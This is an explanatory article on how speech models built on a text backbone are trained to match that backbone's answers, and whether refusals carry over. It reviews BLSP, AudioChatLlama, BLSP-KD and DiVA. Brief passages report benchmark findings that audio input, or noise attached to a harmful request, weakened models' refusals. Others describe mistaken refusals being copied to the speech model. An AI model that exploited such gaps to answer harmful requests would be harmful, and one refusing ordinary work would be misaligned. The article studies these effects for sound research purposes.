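# Can a voice assistant inherit a text model's alignment? Training speech models to match a text model's own answers

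## How a text model is made to answer speech, and what inheriting its alignment would mean

A voice assistant answers spoken requests, either aloud or as text. Most recent ones contain a large language model, a program that has learned from very large amounts of writing to predict the next word. Its developers have usually trained it further to be helpful, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, and this trained tendency is called its alignment. Nearly all of that further training used written requests and answers, so when engineers adapt the model to accept speech, it may not treat a spoken request as it treats the same request typed. Repeating the training with recordings is expensive. Since 2023, several research groups have instead trained the speech version to answer a recording the way the text model answers its transcript.

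### What the text model has learned

After pretraining, a language model only continues text, so it may well respond to a question with more questions. Instruction tuning corrects this by training the model on requests paired with good answers until such answers become likely. Preference training usually follows. *Same Words, Different Judgments* (Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly, 2026) describes the standard pipeline. People or another model compare two answers to the same request, developers train a reward model to predict which answer is preferred, and reinforcement learning then trains the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

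Direct preference optimisation (DPO) does not use a reward model. *NaturalFlow* (2026), a paper on speech translation, describes a version in which each training example contains a request, a chosen answer and a rejected one. The loss falls as the model raises the probability of the chosen answer, and lowers that of the rejected one, relative to a fixed reference copy of the model. A coefficient controls how far the model may drift from that copy.

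Both methods change the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, and so change the probability of each possible next word. After a request for help with a burglary, for example, words that open a refusal become likely. Neither method produces a separate set of rules that could be copied into another model. The first question about inheritance is therefore whether those probabilities stay the same when the request is spoken instead of typed.

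### Encoder, adapter and backbone

The usual speech model has three parts, which *On The Landscape of Spoken Language Models* (Arora, Chang and colleagues, 2025) describes in a common notation. A speech encoder turns the sound wave into a sequence of vectors. An adapter, a comparatively small network, converts these into the kind of vectors the language model uses for words. The language model, called the text backbone here, processes them as if they were part of its prompt and generates an answer.

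The adapter has to shorten the sequence as well as translate it. The encoder of Whisper, OpenAI's speech recogniser and a common choice of speech encoder, emits one vector for every 20 milliseconds of sound, so a ten-second request yields 500 vectors for perhaps thirty words. The adapter in DeSTA2.5-Audio (Lu, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a model built on Whisper and the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, compresses each clip into 64 vectors.

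Builders must then decide which parts to train. Lu and colleagues froze the encoder and the backbone, which left 131 million trainable parameters out of 8.8 billion. Cuervo, Seto and colleagues (2025), in *Closing the Gap Between Text and Speech Understanding in LLMs*, froze only the encoder and trained the adapter and backbone together. Cao, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *X-OPD*, started from a finished speech model and trained the backbone with the encoder and adapter frozen.

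Freezing the backbone keeps its answers to typed requests unchanged, but may not preserve its alignment when the input is speech. *Language-Aware Distillation for Multilingual Instruction-Following Speech LLMs with ASR-Only Supervision* (2026) states that freezing prevents forgetting, the loss of the backbone's original behaviour. Held, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Distilling an End-to-End Voice Assistant Without Instruction Training Data*, say that freezing is not enough. These claims conflict less than they seem to, because the original behaviour can remain in the weights without appearing in response to speech. A recording reaches the backbone as vectors that no typed text ever produced, and an adapter trained on a narrow set of tasks can learn to produce vectors that make the backbone do only those tasks.

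### The cascade

A cascade avoids the difficulty. A speech recogniser transcribes the speech, the unmodified text model answers the transcript, and a speech synthesiser can read the answer aloud. The text model receives only text, so its alignment applies as before. Cao and colleagues note that industry still prefers cascades for this kind of reliability.

The transcript is also where the cascade loses things. Tone, pacing and accent vanish however accurate the recogniser is. Arora and colleagues add that the errors of each stage compound and that running several systems in series costs time. Billa (2026), in *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis*, gives the loss a definition. If $A$ is the audio, $T$ the transcript and $Y$ the correct output for some task, then the "acoustic surplus" is

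$$\Delta I_Y = I(A;Y) - I(T;Y),$$

the information about the correct output that the audio holds, less what the transcript holds. For a factual question the surplus is close to zero. For sarcasm it is not, since the same words can carry opposite meanings.

Current speech models may gain little from hearing what a transcript leaves out. On a test of recognising seven emotions in television dialogue, Billa's cascade of Whisper and Qwen2.5-7B scored 51.8%, while three open speech models scored between 30.2% and 43.6%. The speech models have different backbones from the cascade, so the gap cannot be attributed entirely to how they handle audio, but the result hardly favours direct audio input. Cascades also held up better under background chatter. They can still fail when the recogniser gets a word wrong. In one of Billa's examples, it transcribed "mountie" as "Amante", which removed the only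 clue that a question concerned Canada.

### Why not collect preferences on speech?

The direct way to align a speech model would be to repeat a text model's alignment training with recordings. In late 2024, *WavChat*, a survey of spoken dialogue models, called such work "virtually absent". Since then, Wu, Mazaré and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Spoken Dialogue Models from User Interactions*, have assembled more than 150,000 preference pairs from spoken conversations, and *Optimizing Conversational Quality in Spoken Dialogue Systems with Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses 165,700. In both cases machines supplied the judgments. *SDiaReward* (2026) offers a dataset of 11,000 pairs built specifically for training spoken reward models.

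Human judgments of speech cost more than judgments of text because listening is slow. Broukhim and colleagues had American crowdworkers rate pairs of answers to 100 prompts. Half the workers read the answers and half heard a synthetic voice speak them. Listeners took 136 seconds per trial on average, and readers took 79. Single raters were unreliable in both groups, and listeners needed about nine raters per pair to reach good agreement. With nine raters at the study's pay of $12 an hour, rating one spoken pair costs about $4. A human-labelled set the size of Wu and colleagues' would therefore cost around $600,000, not including the cost of writing the prompts.

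The same experiment is evidence against reusing existing text preferences by reading the answers aloud. Readers and listeners favoured the same answer on 53 of the 100 prompts, about what chance would produce. Agreement rose when the researchers counted only clear winners, so part of the mismatch is noise from near-ties. Because the prompts were innocuous by design, the result doesn't show whether listeners and readers want different refusals.

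Ordinary instruction data for speech are also limited. Held and colleagues point out that the existing data often come from a small pool of speakers or were meant for evaluation.

### Response matching

Transcribed recordings are plentiful because people have spent decades building speech recognisers. Response matching uses them to train a speech model built on a text backbone. Researchers give the transcript to the backbone and save its answer, or the probabilities it assigns to possible answers. They then train the speech model to produce the same answer from the recording. Nobody has to write or rank answers, and the recordings need not contain instructions. If the backbone would refuse the transcript, the speech model learns to refuse the recording. The method assumes, as Held and colleagues state, that "the model should respond similarly to audio and text for most inputs". This assumption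 fails when the voice ought to change the answer.

The word "alignment" has two meanings in this literature. It can mean the trained tendency to be helpful and refuse harm, or it can mean bringing a model's representation of speech into line with its representation of text. Arora and colleagues use both, listing response matching under "implicit alignment" in the second sense and writing a few pages later of aligning models with human preferences. The subtitle of DeSTA2.5-Audio, "Self-Generated Cross-Modal Alignment", uses the second sense, while the title of Wu and colleagues' paper uses the first. Speech–text matching is a clearer name for the second, and a model can do very well at it without ever refusing anything.

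### Distillation and the two KL divergences

Response matching is a form of knowledge distillation, in which a student model learns to reproduce the output of a teacher. Usually the teacher is larger. Here teacher and student generally share a backbone, and what separates them is the input: the teacher reads and the student listens. To train the student one needs a number for how far its next-word probabilities are from the teacher's. The standard choice is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which comes in two directions. Write $T(v)$ and $S(v)$ for the probabilities that teacher and student give to word $v$. In the definitions that Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar (2026), in *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?*, use,

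$$D_{\text{forward}} = \sum_v T(v)\ln\frac{T(v)}{S(v)}, \qquad D_{\text{reverse}} = \sum_v S(v)\ln\frac{S(v)}{T(v)}.$$

Both are zero when the two models agree exactly and positive otherwise. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat.

Take a harmful request and suppose that only two first words are possible, one opening a refusal and the other opening compliance. The teacher, reading the transcript, refuses with probability 0.9 and complies with 0.1. The student, hearing the recording, has 0.6 and 0.4. Then

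$$D_{\text{forward}} = 0.9\ln\tfrac{0.9}{0.6} + 0.1\ln\tfrac{0.1}{0.4} = 0.3649 - 0.1386 \approx 0.23,$$

$$D_{\text{reverse}} = 0.6\ln\tfrac{0.6}{0.9} + 0.4\ln\tfrac{0.4}{0.1} = -0.2433 + 0.5545 \approx 0.31.$$

The reverse figure is larger because it weights each word by the student's probabilities, and this student gives a high probability to something the teacher rarely does. For an overcautious student that refuses with probability 0.99, forward KL is larger, at 0.14 compared with 0.07 for reverse, because the student has nearly dropped an answer that the teacher sometimes gives. Textbooks call forward KL "mode-covering" and reverse KL "mode-seeking", though *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026) cautions that these labels are too simple for what happens in actual training runs.

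The divergence is computed at each position along an answer. Distillation is off-policy if the teacher generated that answer, and on-policy if the student generated it and the teacher only scores it. Piskorz and colleagues stress that the choice of which model generates the answer is separate from the choice of KL direction, although practitioners tend to pair forward KL with off-policy distillation and reverse KL with on-policy distillation.

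A related measure, perplexity, needs only a written answer and one model's probabilities. It is the exponential of the average negative log-probability that the model gives to each word of the answer, so a perplexity of 2 means the model gave each word a probability of one half, on a geometric average. Lu and colleagues used it to measure how unlikely a set of training answers is under the backbone that must learn from them. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, its own answers had a perplexity of 1.61, compared with 2.20 for answers from the 70-billion-parameter version, 3.54 for answers from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 and 4.85 for answers from Google's Gemma 3.

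On words drawn from the teacher, the log of the student's perplexity equals the teacher's unpredictability (its entropy) plus the forward KL. In the refusal example, the student's perplexity on the teacher's choices is 1.74, and the teacher's own is 1.38. Training a student on answers sampled from the teacher therefore lowers forward KL, even if nobody computes it.

### Four things "inherits the alignment" could mean

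In the strictest sense, inheriting alignment means that the speech model gives nearly the same next-word probabilities for a recording as its text backbone gives for the transcript. KL divergence on matched pairs of text and speech tests this, and Cuervo and colleagues measure a version of it that they call cross-modal misalignment. If the probabilities matched perfectly at every position, the two models would have equal scores and refusal rates. A small average divergence is a much weaker guarantee. Suppose the student above differs from its teacher only at the first word of a hundred-word answer. Its average forward KL is about 0.002 nats, which would please most researchers, but its refusal rate has fallen from 90% to 60%.

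In a looser sense, a speech model inherits its backbone's alignment if it scores as well on benchmarks. The text–speech gap is the backbone's accuracy on written questions minus the speech model's accuracy on the same questions spoken, and its size depends heavily on the baseline. On a spoken set of reasoning problems, Cao and colleagues found that Qwen3-Omni, Alibaba's model for speech and text, scored 85.7. It scored 92.1 on typed versions of the problems, and the text-only model they take as its base scored 97.7, so the gap is about six points against its own text mode and twelve against the base. Equal totals can also hide different answers, so Billa compares each speech model, question by question, with a cascade built on the same backbone. Ultravox, an open speech model, agreed with its cascade almost completely on a news-classification task, and when both were wrong they picked the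 same wrong label 96% of the time. Qwen2-Audio agreed with its own cascade much less, on some tasks only moderately. Benchmark scores like these mostly measure knowledge and reasoning, which a model can keep while its manner of answering changes.

Equal user preference is harder to establish. People would have to compare the speech model's answers with the backbone's answers to the same requests and show no consistent favourite. In the best-known result in this area, users preferred the model of Held and colleagues in 72% of trials, but they were comparing it with Qwen2-Audio, another speech model on a different backbone. Matching the text model may also be the wrong goal, since a reply that reads well can be tiresome to hear. *Speech-Worthy Alignment for Japanese SpeechLLMs via Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) first matched speech to text, then used preference training to move the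 model away from the written-style answers that exact copying would preserve.

The sense of inheriting alignment closest to safety is that the model refuses harmful requests equally often in speech and in writing. The test gives the model the same harmful requests in both forms and counts the refusals. It also needs harmless requests, because otherwise a model that refuses everything would pass. The evidence so far conflicts. In *VoxSafeBench* (2026), a benchmark that runs such paired tests, every open model refused more than 91% of plainly worded harmful requests, and switching to audio weakened refusals only slightly. Google's Gemini 3 Pro refused spoken requests more often, 92.1% against 82.5% for English text. *RedVox* (2026), which covers several languages and counts controversial answers as well as unsafe ones, found that open models gave more such answers to speech than to text. Merely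 attaching silence or noise to a harmful written request raised the share of harmful answers, by up to 20% for the open model Voxtral. The different ways of counting may explain part of the conflict, but the noise result is still a problem for response matching because the words of the request had not changed.

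## BLSP and AudioChatLlama: training on the text model's written replies to transcripts

Response matching dates from 2023, when two groups developed much the same method. *BLSP* (Wang, Liao and colleagues, 2023) trained a small adapter between a frozen speech encoder and Llama 2, Meta's open language model. *AudioChatLlama* (Fathullah, Wu and colleagues, 2023) trained an entire speech encoder to feed the chat version of Llama 2.

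Both save the text model's reply to a transcript, then adjust the speech components until the text model, given the recording instead, assigns that reply a high probability. With $s$ for the recording, $y_1, y_2, \dots$ for the words of the saved reply and $\theta$ for the weights of the speech components, training minimises

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_j \log p_\theta(y_j \mid s, y_1, \dots, y_{j-1}).$$

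This calculation uses the text model but never changes its weights. When the text model assigns the saved reply a low probability, training can raise that probability only by changing the vectors the model receives. The adapter or encoder must therefore learn to produce vectors that affect the text model as the transcript did.

### What went wrong with transcripts as targets

Speech-recognition datasets already pair each recording with a text, so the easiest way to train a speech model is to have it write out that text. Similar training had worked for images, where models trained on captions could still follow written prompts. Before BLSP, Wang and colleagues tried this on speech with 100 differently worded transcription instructions, using the same architecture and recordings they later used for BLSP. The model transcribed well, but when told to translate, classify an intent or judge sentiment,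 it scored zero on every test. ChatGPT rated 0% of its answers to questions about spoken passages as acceptable.

The backbone had not lost any abilities, since its weights had not changed. To find out what had happened, the researchers recorded its internal state just before it began to answer, under instructions to continue the text, classify its sentiment, transcribe it or translate it. They compared these states by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way. For the same recording under different instructions, the similarity was at least 0.991. Between a recording and its transcript under the same instruction, it ranged from 0.106 to 0.328. Given speech, the backbone therefore reached nearly the same state whatever the instruction, and that state was far from the one produced by text.

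In effect, the adapter had learned to produce output that worked as a command to transcribe. On LibriSpeech, a standard set of audiobook recordings, the transcription-trained model got 3.7% of words wrong, while the same Llama got 5.6% wrong when given the correct text and asked to repeat it. On TED talks the figures were 4.5% and 14.5%. The model copied more accurately from sound than from text, which suggests that it wasn't following the typed instruction in its usual way.

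Later experiments show that the failure depends on the training setup. Fan, Ren and colleagues (2024), in *AlignFormer*, trained on 38,000 hours of transcribed English with a frozen 3.8-billion-parameter model from Microsoft's Phi family. When the instruction came before the recording in training, the model followed only 15% of new instructions and otherwise transcribed the recording. When the recording came first, it followed 85%. They argue that the model easily overfits to a fixed opening instruction, whereas a different recording at the start of each example works like a varied prompt. With the recording first, an adapter that emits roughly one vector per word raised the figure to 99%.

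Yadav, Sitaram and colleagues (2026), in *DirectSpeech2LLM*, call the failure "prompt overfitting" and prevent it differently. They train the encoder to recognise words by how close its vectors lie to the frozen model's word vectors, which keeps speech in the region that text occupies. On English-to-German translation, a task absent from training, this scored 15.9 on BLEU, a measure of word overlap with a reference translation, while a conventional recognition layer in a matched set-up scored 1.3. The best version, trained on nearly three times as much speech, scored 21.1, about the same as its cascade's 21.0. *Adapting Text LLMs to Speech via Multimodal Depth Up-Scaling* (2026) reports that a backbone fully retrained on transcription produced repeated tokens when asked to translate or summarise, while adding new layers to the backbone and training them on the same task preserved those abilities.

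Yadav and colleagues point out that transcription training also takes less compute, because it needs one pass through the language model while response matching needs two. But their experiments and those of Fan and colleagues tested translation and question answering, not whether refusals survive this kind of training.

### BLSP: continuing the transcript

To train BLSP, Wang and colleagues used text written by its backbone, Llama, as the target instead of the transcript. They told Llama to continue each transcript in an engaging style, in fewer than 40 words, and collected 8.8 million continuations of English speech from three public datasets. They then trained an adapter on top of Whisper-small's frozen encoder to make Llama produce the same continuation from the recording.

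BLSP uses continuation because it is close to a language model's usual task of predicting what comes next in any kind of text, and because the continuations are varied enough not to tie the adapter to one task. Another reason may be that the backbone, when told to continue, would already write these very words if it had the transcript, so the adapter only has to supply the content of the speech. A verbatim transcript is a different sort of target, since Llama did not reliably produce one even from perfect text.

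The similarity between the model's internal states for a recording and for its transcript rose to between 0.785 and 0.900. The states for the same recording now differed by instruction, with similarities from 0.278 to 0.745. When one training example in ten asked the model to repeat the words, its transcription error rate on TED talks fell from 23.1% to 8.1%, its translation improved, and it could still follow other instructions.

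To test general understanding, the researchers took 1,460 clips from a speech-recognition test set, each with a transcript of 40 to 60 words. ChatGPT wrote a question about each transcript and judged whether the models' answers were acceptable. Llama gave acceptable answers 94.5% of the time when it read the true transcripts, and BLSP did so 88.5% of the time when it heard the clips. A cascade built around Whisper-small reached 91.3%. The closest comparison to BLSP is a cascade whose recogniser used the same encoder and adapter design and the same training recordings, which scored 88.6%.

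These results suggest that BLSP kept the backbone's ability to answer questions about as well as a comparable cascade, without writing out a transcript. The margin of a tenth of a point is not meaningful. Wang, Liao and colleagues (2024) inspected ChatGPT's judgments by hand in their follow-up, *BLSP-KD*, and found them unreliable for comparing models of this kind. The gap between 0% and 88.5% is far too large for that problem to explain.

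The test is also weak evidence about alignment in the fuller sense. The question came as text and the recording was only a passage to understand, so the model wasn't answering a spoken request. The backbone had little alignment to pass on, because Wang and colleagues used the plain 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 instead of the official chat version. They tuned it on Alpaca, a public set of 52,000 written instructions with answers, and did no preference training. They warned that feeding continuous speech vectors to a language model might compromise its trained harmlessness, helpfulness and honesty, and left the question to future work.

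As a side effect of training on English-only continuations, the finished model answered in English even when the user spoke Mandarin. It could partly understand Mandarin, although its adapter was trained only on English speech.

### AudioChatLlama: replying to audiobooks

Fathullah and colleagues built AudioChatLlama on the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2-chat, which they kept frozen. Meta had already trained this model on human preferences, so it had more alignment to preserve than BLSP's backbone. They also dropped the instruction that BLSP gave with each transcript. They put the transcript where a user's message normally goes and left the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model) empty, so Llama-2-chat replied as if someone had typed it. The transcripts came from the English part of Multilingual LibriSpeech, about 45,000 hours of audiobooks cut into clips of up to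 20 seconds.

Few such clips make sense as messages to an assistant. Many begin or end mid-sentence, and Llama-2-chat usually apologised or guessed at what the user meant. It answered a statement that Raniero was married to Francesca, the daughter of a wise and influential man, with "Ah, I see!", then restated the fact and offered to say more about the family.

These replies are still usable, because training needs only the reply that the text model gives to the transcript. The reply carries information about the transcript, and the encoder can lower its loss only by conveying that information. In one of Fathullah and colleagues' examples, the transcript is a scrap of old verse that ends with the names of a signatory and his secretary. Llama-2-chat treated it as a request to forge a signature and declined because forgery is illegal and unethical. The speech model thus received a training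 example of a refusal, although nobody had written a harmful request or labelled anything as unsafe. The refusal was a mistake, and response matching copies the text model's mistaken refusals as well as its justified ones.

Fathullah and colleagues then measured the probability that AudioChatLlama assigned to the replies Llama-2-chat gave to the true transcripts. On audiobooks, the response perplexity was 1.544 for AudioChatLlama, 1.383 for Llama-2-chat reading the transcript and 1.575 for the best of three cascades. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions that they had a synthetic voice read aloud, the figures were 1.422, 1.273 and 1.709 respectively.

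In logarithms, the speech model loses about 0.11 nats per word of the reply relative to text on audiobooks, and the cascade loses 0.13. On real questions the speech model again loses 0.11, which is encouraging for a system trained only on literary fragments, while the cascade loses 0.29. But the cascades were weak, since even their best recogniser got 7.5% of words wrong on the audiobooks and 10.3% on the questions. An average over whole replies also can't reveal a difference concentrated in the opening words, where a refusal begins.

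Human judges compared how often the speech model's replies and the best cascade's replies agreed with a reference answer. Fathullah and colleagues sorted questions by how badly the cascade's recogniser had transcribed them, and drew 50 at each of three levels. They did this once with the synthetic TriviaQA questions and once with questions that people had read aloud.

| Questions | Recogniser's word errors | Cascade | AudioChatLlama |
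|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic voice | 37.5% | 40% | 52% |
| Synthetic voice | 14.3% | 60% | 70% |
| Synthetic voice | 4.3% | 80% | 80% |
| Human voices | 31.5% | 42% | 48% |
| Human voices | 13.3% | 50% | 58% |
| Human voices | 3.5% | 80% | 78% |

The speech model and the cascade were level when the recogniser did well, but the speech model was ahead by three to six questions out of 50 when the recogniser did badly. Each of those differences is small enough to be chance, though all four favour the speech model. Sorting by the cascade's own mistakes also biases the comparison towards the speech model, because the hard groups are made up of clips on which the cascade failed, and the speech model may have handled some of them well.

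The cascade and AudioChatLlama fail in different ways. In one example, the cascade's speech recogniser turned "github repo" into "gi hub reble", and the cascade gave advice about a tool called GiRemote. AudioChatLlama answered the intended question about GitHub. In another, the recogniser correctly transcribed a question about the historian Joseph Scaliger, but AudioChatLlama described the economist Joseph Schumpeter. This second kind of error is harder to catch because there is no transcript that a user or filter could check for the wrong name.

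Meta extended the method to its next generation of models, Llama 3. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes an experimental speech interface whose dialogue training included Llama 3's replies to the transcripts of 60,000 hours of speech. The developers added 25,000 hours of synthetic speech made from written prompts they had used to tune Llama 3, choosing short, simple prompts that resembled talk. They also trained on transcription and translation, each with its own system prompt, and left the language model unchanged. In their safety test, 0.84% of harmless English recordings drew a toxic answer from the 8-billion-parameter version, compared with 1.44% for Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. They did not run Llama 3 on the transcripts of the same recordings, so the test does not show whether the low rate came from the text model.

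### Whether refusals came across

Neither 2023 paper counted refusals. Shao, Liu and colleagues (2026) did so in *AzeroS*, a speech model from Tencent with a newer backbone. They froze Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and a speech encoder, trained only a connecting adapter on about 3,500 hours of speech, and varied the training target together with the instruction that accompanied the recording. One run used the raw transcript as the target, with various prompts to transcribe. Another used the backbone's own attempt to repeat the transcript, with an instruction to repeat. The last used the backbone's free reply with no instruction, which is how AudioChatLlama was trained.

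The next test used harmful requests from VoiceBench, a benchmark of spoken requests. The model trained on raw transcripts refused 3.46% of them, the one trained on the backbone's repetitions refused 95.96%, and the one trained on the backbone's free replies refused 98.27%. The backbone, Qwen, refused 99.04% when given the requests as text. The model trained on free replies still scored 4.32 on one set of open-ended questions, against the backbone's 4.66, so its refusals did not simply reflect general caution.

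The first model did not necessarily help with the requests outside the 3.46%. Shao and colleagues attribute its poor results across the benchmark to memorised transcription habits, and transcribing a harmful request is neither refusing nor obeying it.

It is more surprising that the repetitions helped so much, given how little they differ from transcripts. In one example, the backbone only added "Repeat the above content" before the sentence. In another, in Chinese, it changed "our area" to "your area", as a person answering the speaker might. Shao and colleagues suggest that such small variations are harder to reproduce and so force a closer match between speech and text. The explanation given above for BLSP's continuations would also fit, because the repetitions are what this backbone writes when it reads the transcript, while the raw transcript is sometimes not what it would write. However,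 the instructions changed along with the targets, and Shao and colleagues credit the further gain from free replies to having no instruction at all.

This is the best evidence from this family of systems that a frozen backbone's refusals can carry over to speech without safety data. The recordings were of acted emotions, interviews, read sentences and everyday dialogue, and none were collected for harmful content. However, the test used plain requests, which the backbone refused almost every time. Requests that it refuses only some of the time would be a harder test of the method.

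### BLSP-KD: from copying words to matching probabilities

The 2023 loss has a flaw when the text model is unsure whether to comply with a request. Both teams generated the replies with greedy decoding, which takes the most probable word at every step, and then trained the speech model to make those words as probable as possible. Suppose the text model, given a borderline request, opens with a refusal with probability 0.4 and with compliance with probability 0.6. Greedy decoding picks compliance. The loss is then lowest when the speech model complies with probability 1, so the training target no longer reflects the 40% chance of refusal. Random sampling would avoid this on average, but it would require many replies per transcript.

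Wang and colleagues made the general form of this argument in BLSP-KD. A loss that rewards copying one reply, they wrote, could override behaviour that developers had carefully tuned with human feedback, even when the language model itself is frozen. Their remedy was to match the teacher's whole distribution over next words. For a transcript $x$, a recording $s$ and a written reply $y$, the loss is

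$$\ell_{\text{resp}} = -\sum_j \sum_w p(w \mid x, y_{<j}) \, \log p_\theta(w \mid s, y_{<j}),$$

where $w$ runs over the entire vocabulary and $y_{<j}$ is the part of the reply before position $j$. This is the forward KL divergence plus the teacher's entropy, which training cannot change. In the borderline case the loss is now smallest when the speech model also refuses with probability 0.4. The reply that supplies the context still comes from the teacher, so the distillation remains off-policy; later systems train on the speech model's own answers.

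BLSP-KD's other change was to cut the speech into word-like units. Ordinary adapters shorten the encoder's output by a fixed factor, so a slow speaker produces more vectors than a fast one for the same sentence. The BLSP-KD adapter instead gives every encoder vector a weight between 0 and 1, an estimate of how much of a word it contains. It adds the weights from left to right and closes a unit each time the total reaches 1. With weights of 0.3, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.8, the first unit takes the full weight of the first two vectors and half the weight of the third, and the second unit takes the rest. Each unit is a weighted sum of its vectors. An extra loss penalises any difference between the sum of all the weights and the number of text tokens (the words or word pieces that the language model reads).

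Once each token has a unit of its own, the researchers can compare the text model with the speech model while the request is still coming in, before any reply exists:

$$\ell_{\text{input}} = -\sum_i \sum_w p(w \mid x_{<i}) \, \log p_\theta(w \mid s_{<i}).$$

This loss trains the speech model to predict the same next word as the text model after the first few words of a sentence. It needs only recordings and transcripts, not written replies. *Language-Aware Distillation for Multilingual Instruction-Following Speech LLMs with ASR-Only Supervision* also uses only paired speech and transcripts to train an adapter for a frozen 8-billion-parameter model.

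Wang and colleagues rebuilt BLSP with a stronger backbone, Alibaba's Qwen-7B-chat, and the encoder of Whisper-large-v2 to test one change at a time on the same 3,000 hours of speech. They stopped using ChatGPT as a judge and instead scored each answer to speech by its word overlap with Qwen's answer to the true transcript. This "Self-BLEU" measures how well the speech model inherited the backbone's behavior more directly than accuracy does, because the backbone's answer is the reference.

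| System | Self-BLEU, question answering | BLEU, translation |
|---|---|---|
| BLSP: copied words, fixed-rate adapter | 42.4 | 20.1 |
| Matched distributions, fixed-rate adapter | 46.1 | 21.5 |
| Copied words, word-like units | 40.4 | 20.6 |
| Matched distributions, word-like units | 45.8 | 22.0 |
| Input loss only, word-like units | 44.4 | 21.2 |
| Cascade with the same design and data | 45.2 | 20.9 |
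| Cascade with Whisper-large-v2 | 50.3 | 24.3 |

Matching distributions improved results with either adapter, by about four or five points on question answering and 1.4 on translation. Word-like units improved translation but made question answering slightly worse. The version trained with the input loss alone did better on both tasks than BLSP, which needed a written continuation for every recording.

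The answers from all of these systems differ considerably in wording from the backbone's own. Even the cascade with Whisper-large-v2, in which the unmodified Qwen reads a good transcript, scored only 50.3 out of 100, because a single misheard word can change the rest of a greedily decoded answer. The measure therefore exaggerates differences in meaning. The best speech model on this test, whose encoder was also unfrozen, still scored below that cascade, at 47.1. Wang and colleagues note that Whisper was trained on 680,000 hours of speech.

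They also tried adapting the language model itself. Ordinary fine-tuning is risky under this loss because the student and teacher share weights, so training could reduce the divergence by changing how the model responds to text, which it is meant to preserve. The researchers therefore added small trainable corrections that act only at the positions where speech enters, without changing how the model processes text. Translation improved slightly, and question answering fell from 47.1 to 46.3. The paper argues that the new loss protects what the backbone learned from human feedback, but its experiments cover translation, question answering and transcription, and none includes a harmful request.

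## DiVA: matching the text model's internal state and first word

BLSP-KD compared the speech model with its text model at every word of a reply, so the text model first had to write a reply to each transcript. The Distilled Voice Assistant (DiVA) needs no replies. Held and colleagues run the text model on a transcript only up to the point where it would choose its first word, then train the speech model, given the recording, to reach the same internal state at that point.

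The DiVA paper describes this as transferring alignment from one kind of input to another. DiVA is built on Llama 3 8B Instruct, which Meta had tuned as an assistant, so it has more alignment to inherit than BLSP did.

### Whisper's decoder as the adapter

Llama's weights stay frozen during training. The speech side comes from Whisper-large-v3, a recogniser with 1.5 billion parameters. Most builders of speech models keep only Whisper's encoder and discard its decoder, the half that writes the transcript. Held and colleagues keep both and convert the decoder into the adapter.

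Whisper's decoder already does something close to the adapter's job, because it has learned to find words in the encoder's output through cross-attention. A cross-attention layer compares a query vector with every encoder vector and returns a weighted mix of them, with most of the weight on the closest matches. When Whisper transcribes, the queries come from the words it has written so far. DiVA replaces those words with 448 learned query vectors that are the same for every recording, and starts training from Whisper's cross-attention parameters. This type of adapter is called a Q-Former. It produces 448 vectors for a recording of any length, and a final layer resizes them to match Llama's word vectors.

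The borrowed weights made a large difference. The full system scored 55.2 on spoken question answering, while an adapter of the same design trained from scratch scored 47.6. A plain feed-forward network, closer to what Alibaba's Qwen audio models use, scored 29.5. The 3,500 hours of training speech were probably too little for an adapter trained from scratch to learn where the words are in the audio.

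Those hours are the English part of Common Voice 17, a public collection of sentences that volunteers read aloud and recorded on their own devices. It has 93,725 speakers from around the world. The training set contains no instructions, answers or rankings. Training went through the data about twice and took some 12 hours on a pod of Google's TPU v4 chips. A version built on the smaller Llama 3.2 used the same corpus and method, according to Hugging Face's *Model Card for Diva Llama 3.2 3B*.

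### Two losses

Suppose that a transcript has $N$ tokens, that $t_1, \dots, t_N$ are Llama's own vectors for them, and that $a_1, \dots, a_{448}$ are the vectors the adapter produces from the recording. The embedding loss is

$$L_{\text{embed}} = \sum_{n=1}^{N} \lVert t_n - a_{448-N+n} \rVert_2 .$$

This loss pulls the last $N$ audio vectors towards the word vectors of the transcript. If it reached zero, Llama would receive the transcript's word vectors, preceded by $448-N$ other vectors. Held and colleagues use the end of the sequence because positions in Whisper's decoder cannot attend to later ones. The last vectors therefore depend on all the earlier ones, and an error in them gives every position a training signal.

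Transcripts of 16,411 Common Voice test clips averaged 15 tokens and never exceeded 39, so the embedding loss leaves more than 90% of the audio vectors unconstrained. The paper treats these vectors as room for tone and other information missing from the transcript, but neither loss gives the adapter a reason to put tone there, since both targets come from the transcript. The paper acknowledges in its limitations that DiVA can learn only those features of a voice that overlap with the text.

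The state loss acts at the other end of Llama. After its last layer, Llama 3 8B holds a list of 4,096 numbers, the hidden state, from which it works out the next word. With $h_t$ for the state after the transcript and $h_s$ for the state after the recording, the loss is

$$L_{\text{state}} = \lVert h_s - h_t \rVert_2 .$$

Llama multiplies a hidden state by an output matrix $O$, which has one row for each of about 128,000 tokens, to get a score for each token. The softmax function then turns these scores into probabilities, which are positive and sum to 1. Computing a KL divergence requires all of the scores at every training step, whereas computing the distance between two hidden states requires only the 4,096 numbers in each.

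Held and colleagues save more computation in DiVA's state loss by comparing the states only at the position where Llama predicts the first word after the request. That word matters a great deal for refusals.

The training does less to make later words match. "I" can begin both "I can't help with that" and "I'd be glad to", so even a perfect match on the first word may not settle whether the model refuses. To write its second word, Llama also uses its internal vectors for every earlier position, including all 448 that came from the audio, and a match at the final position does not determine those vectors. The paper cites earlier work showing that the probabilities for a single next word reveal much of the text that came before, which is a reason to expect later words to match too, but not a guarantee.

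### When the two states cannot be equal

The state loss is a substitute for KL divergence, and the paper defends it with a lemma. If $\theta$ stands for the trainable weights, $P_t$ for the teacher's next-word probabilities and $P_s$ for the student's, the lemma is that

$$\arg\min_\theta \lVert h_s - h_t \rVert_2 \;\subset\; \arg\min_\theta \mathrm{KL}(P_t, P_s).$$

In words, any weights that bring the states as close together as possible also make the KL divergence as small as possible. Teacher and student share the frozen matrix $O$, so equal states give equal scores, equal probabilities and a divergence of zero, the lowest possible value. Unequal states can also give equal probabilities, since softmax ignores a constant added to every score, so the lemma is an inclusion rather than an equality.

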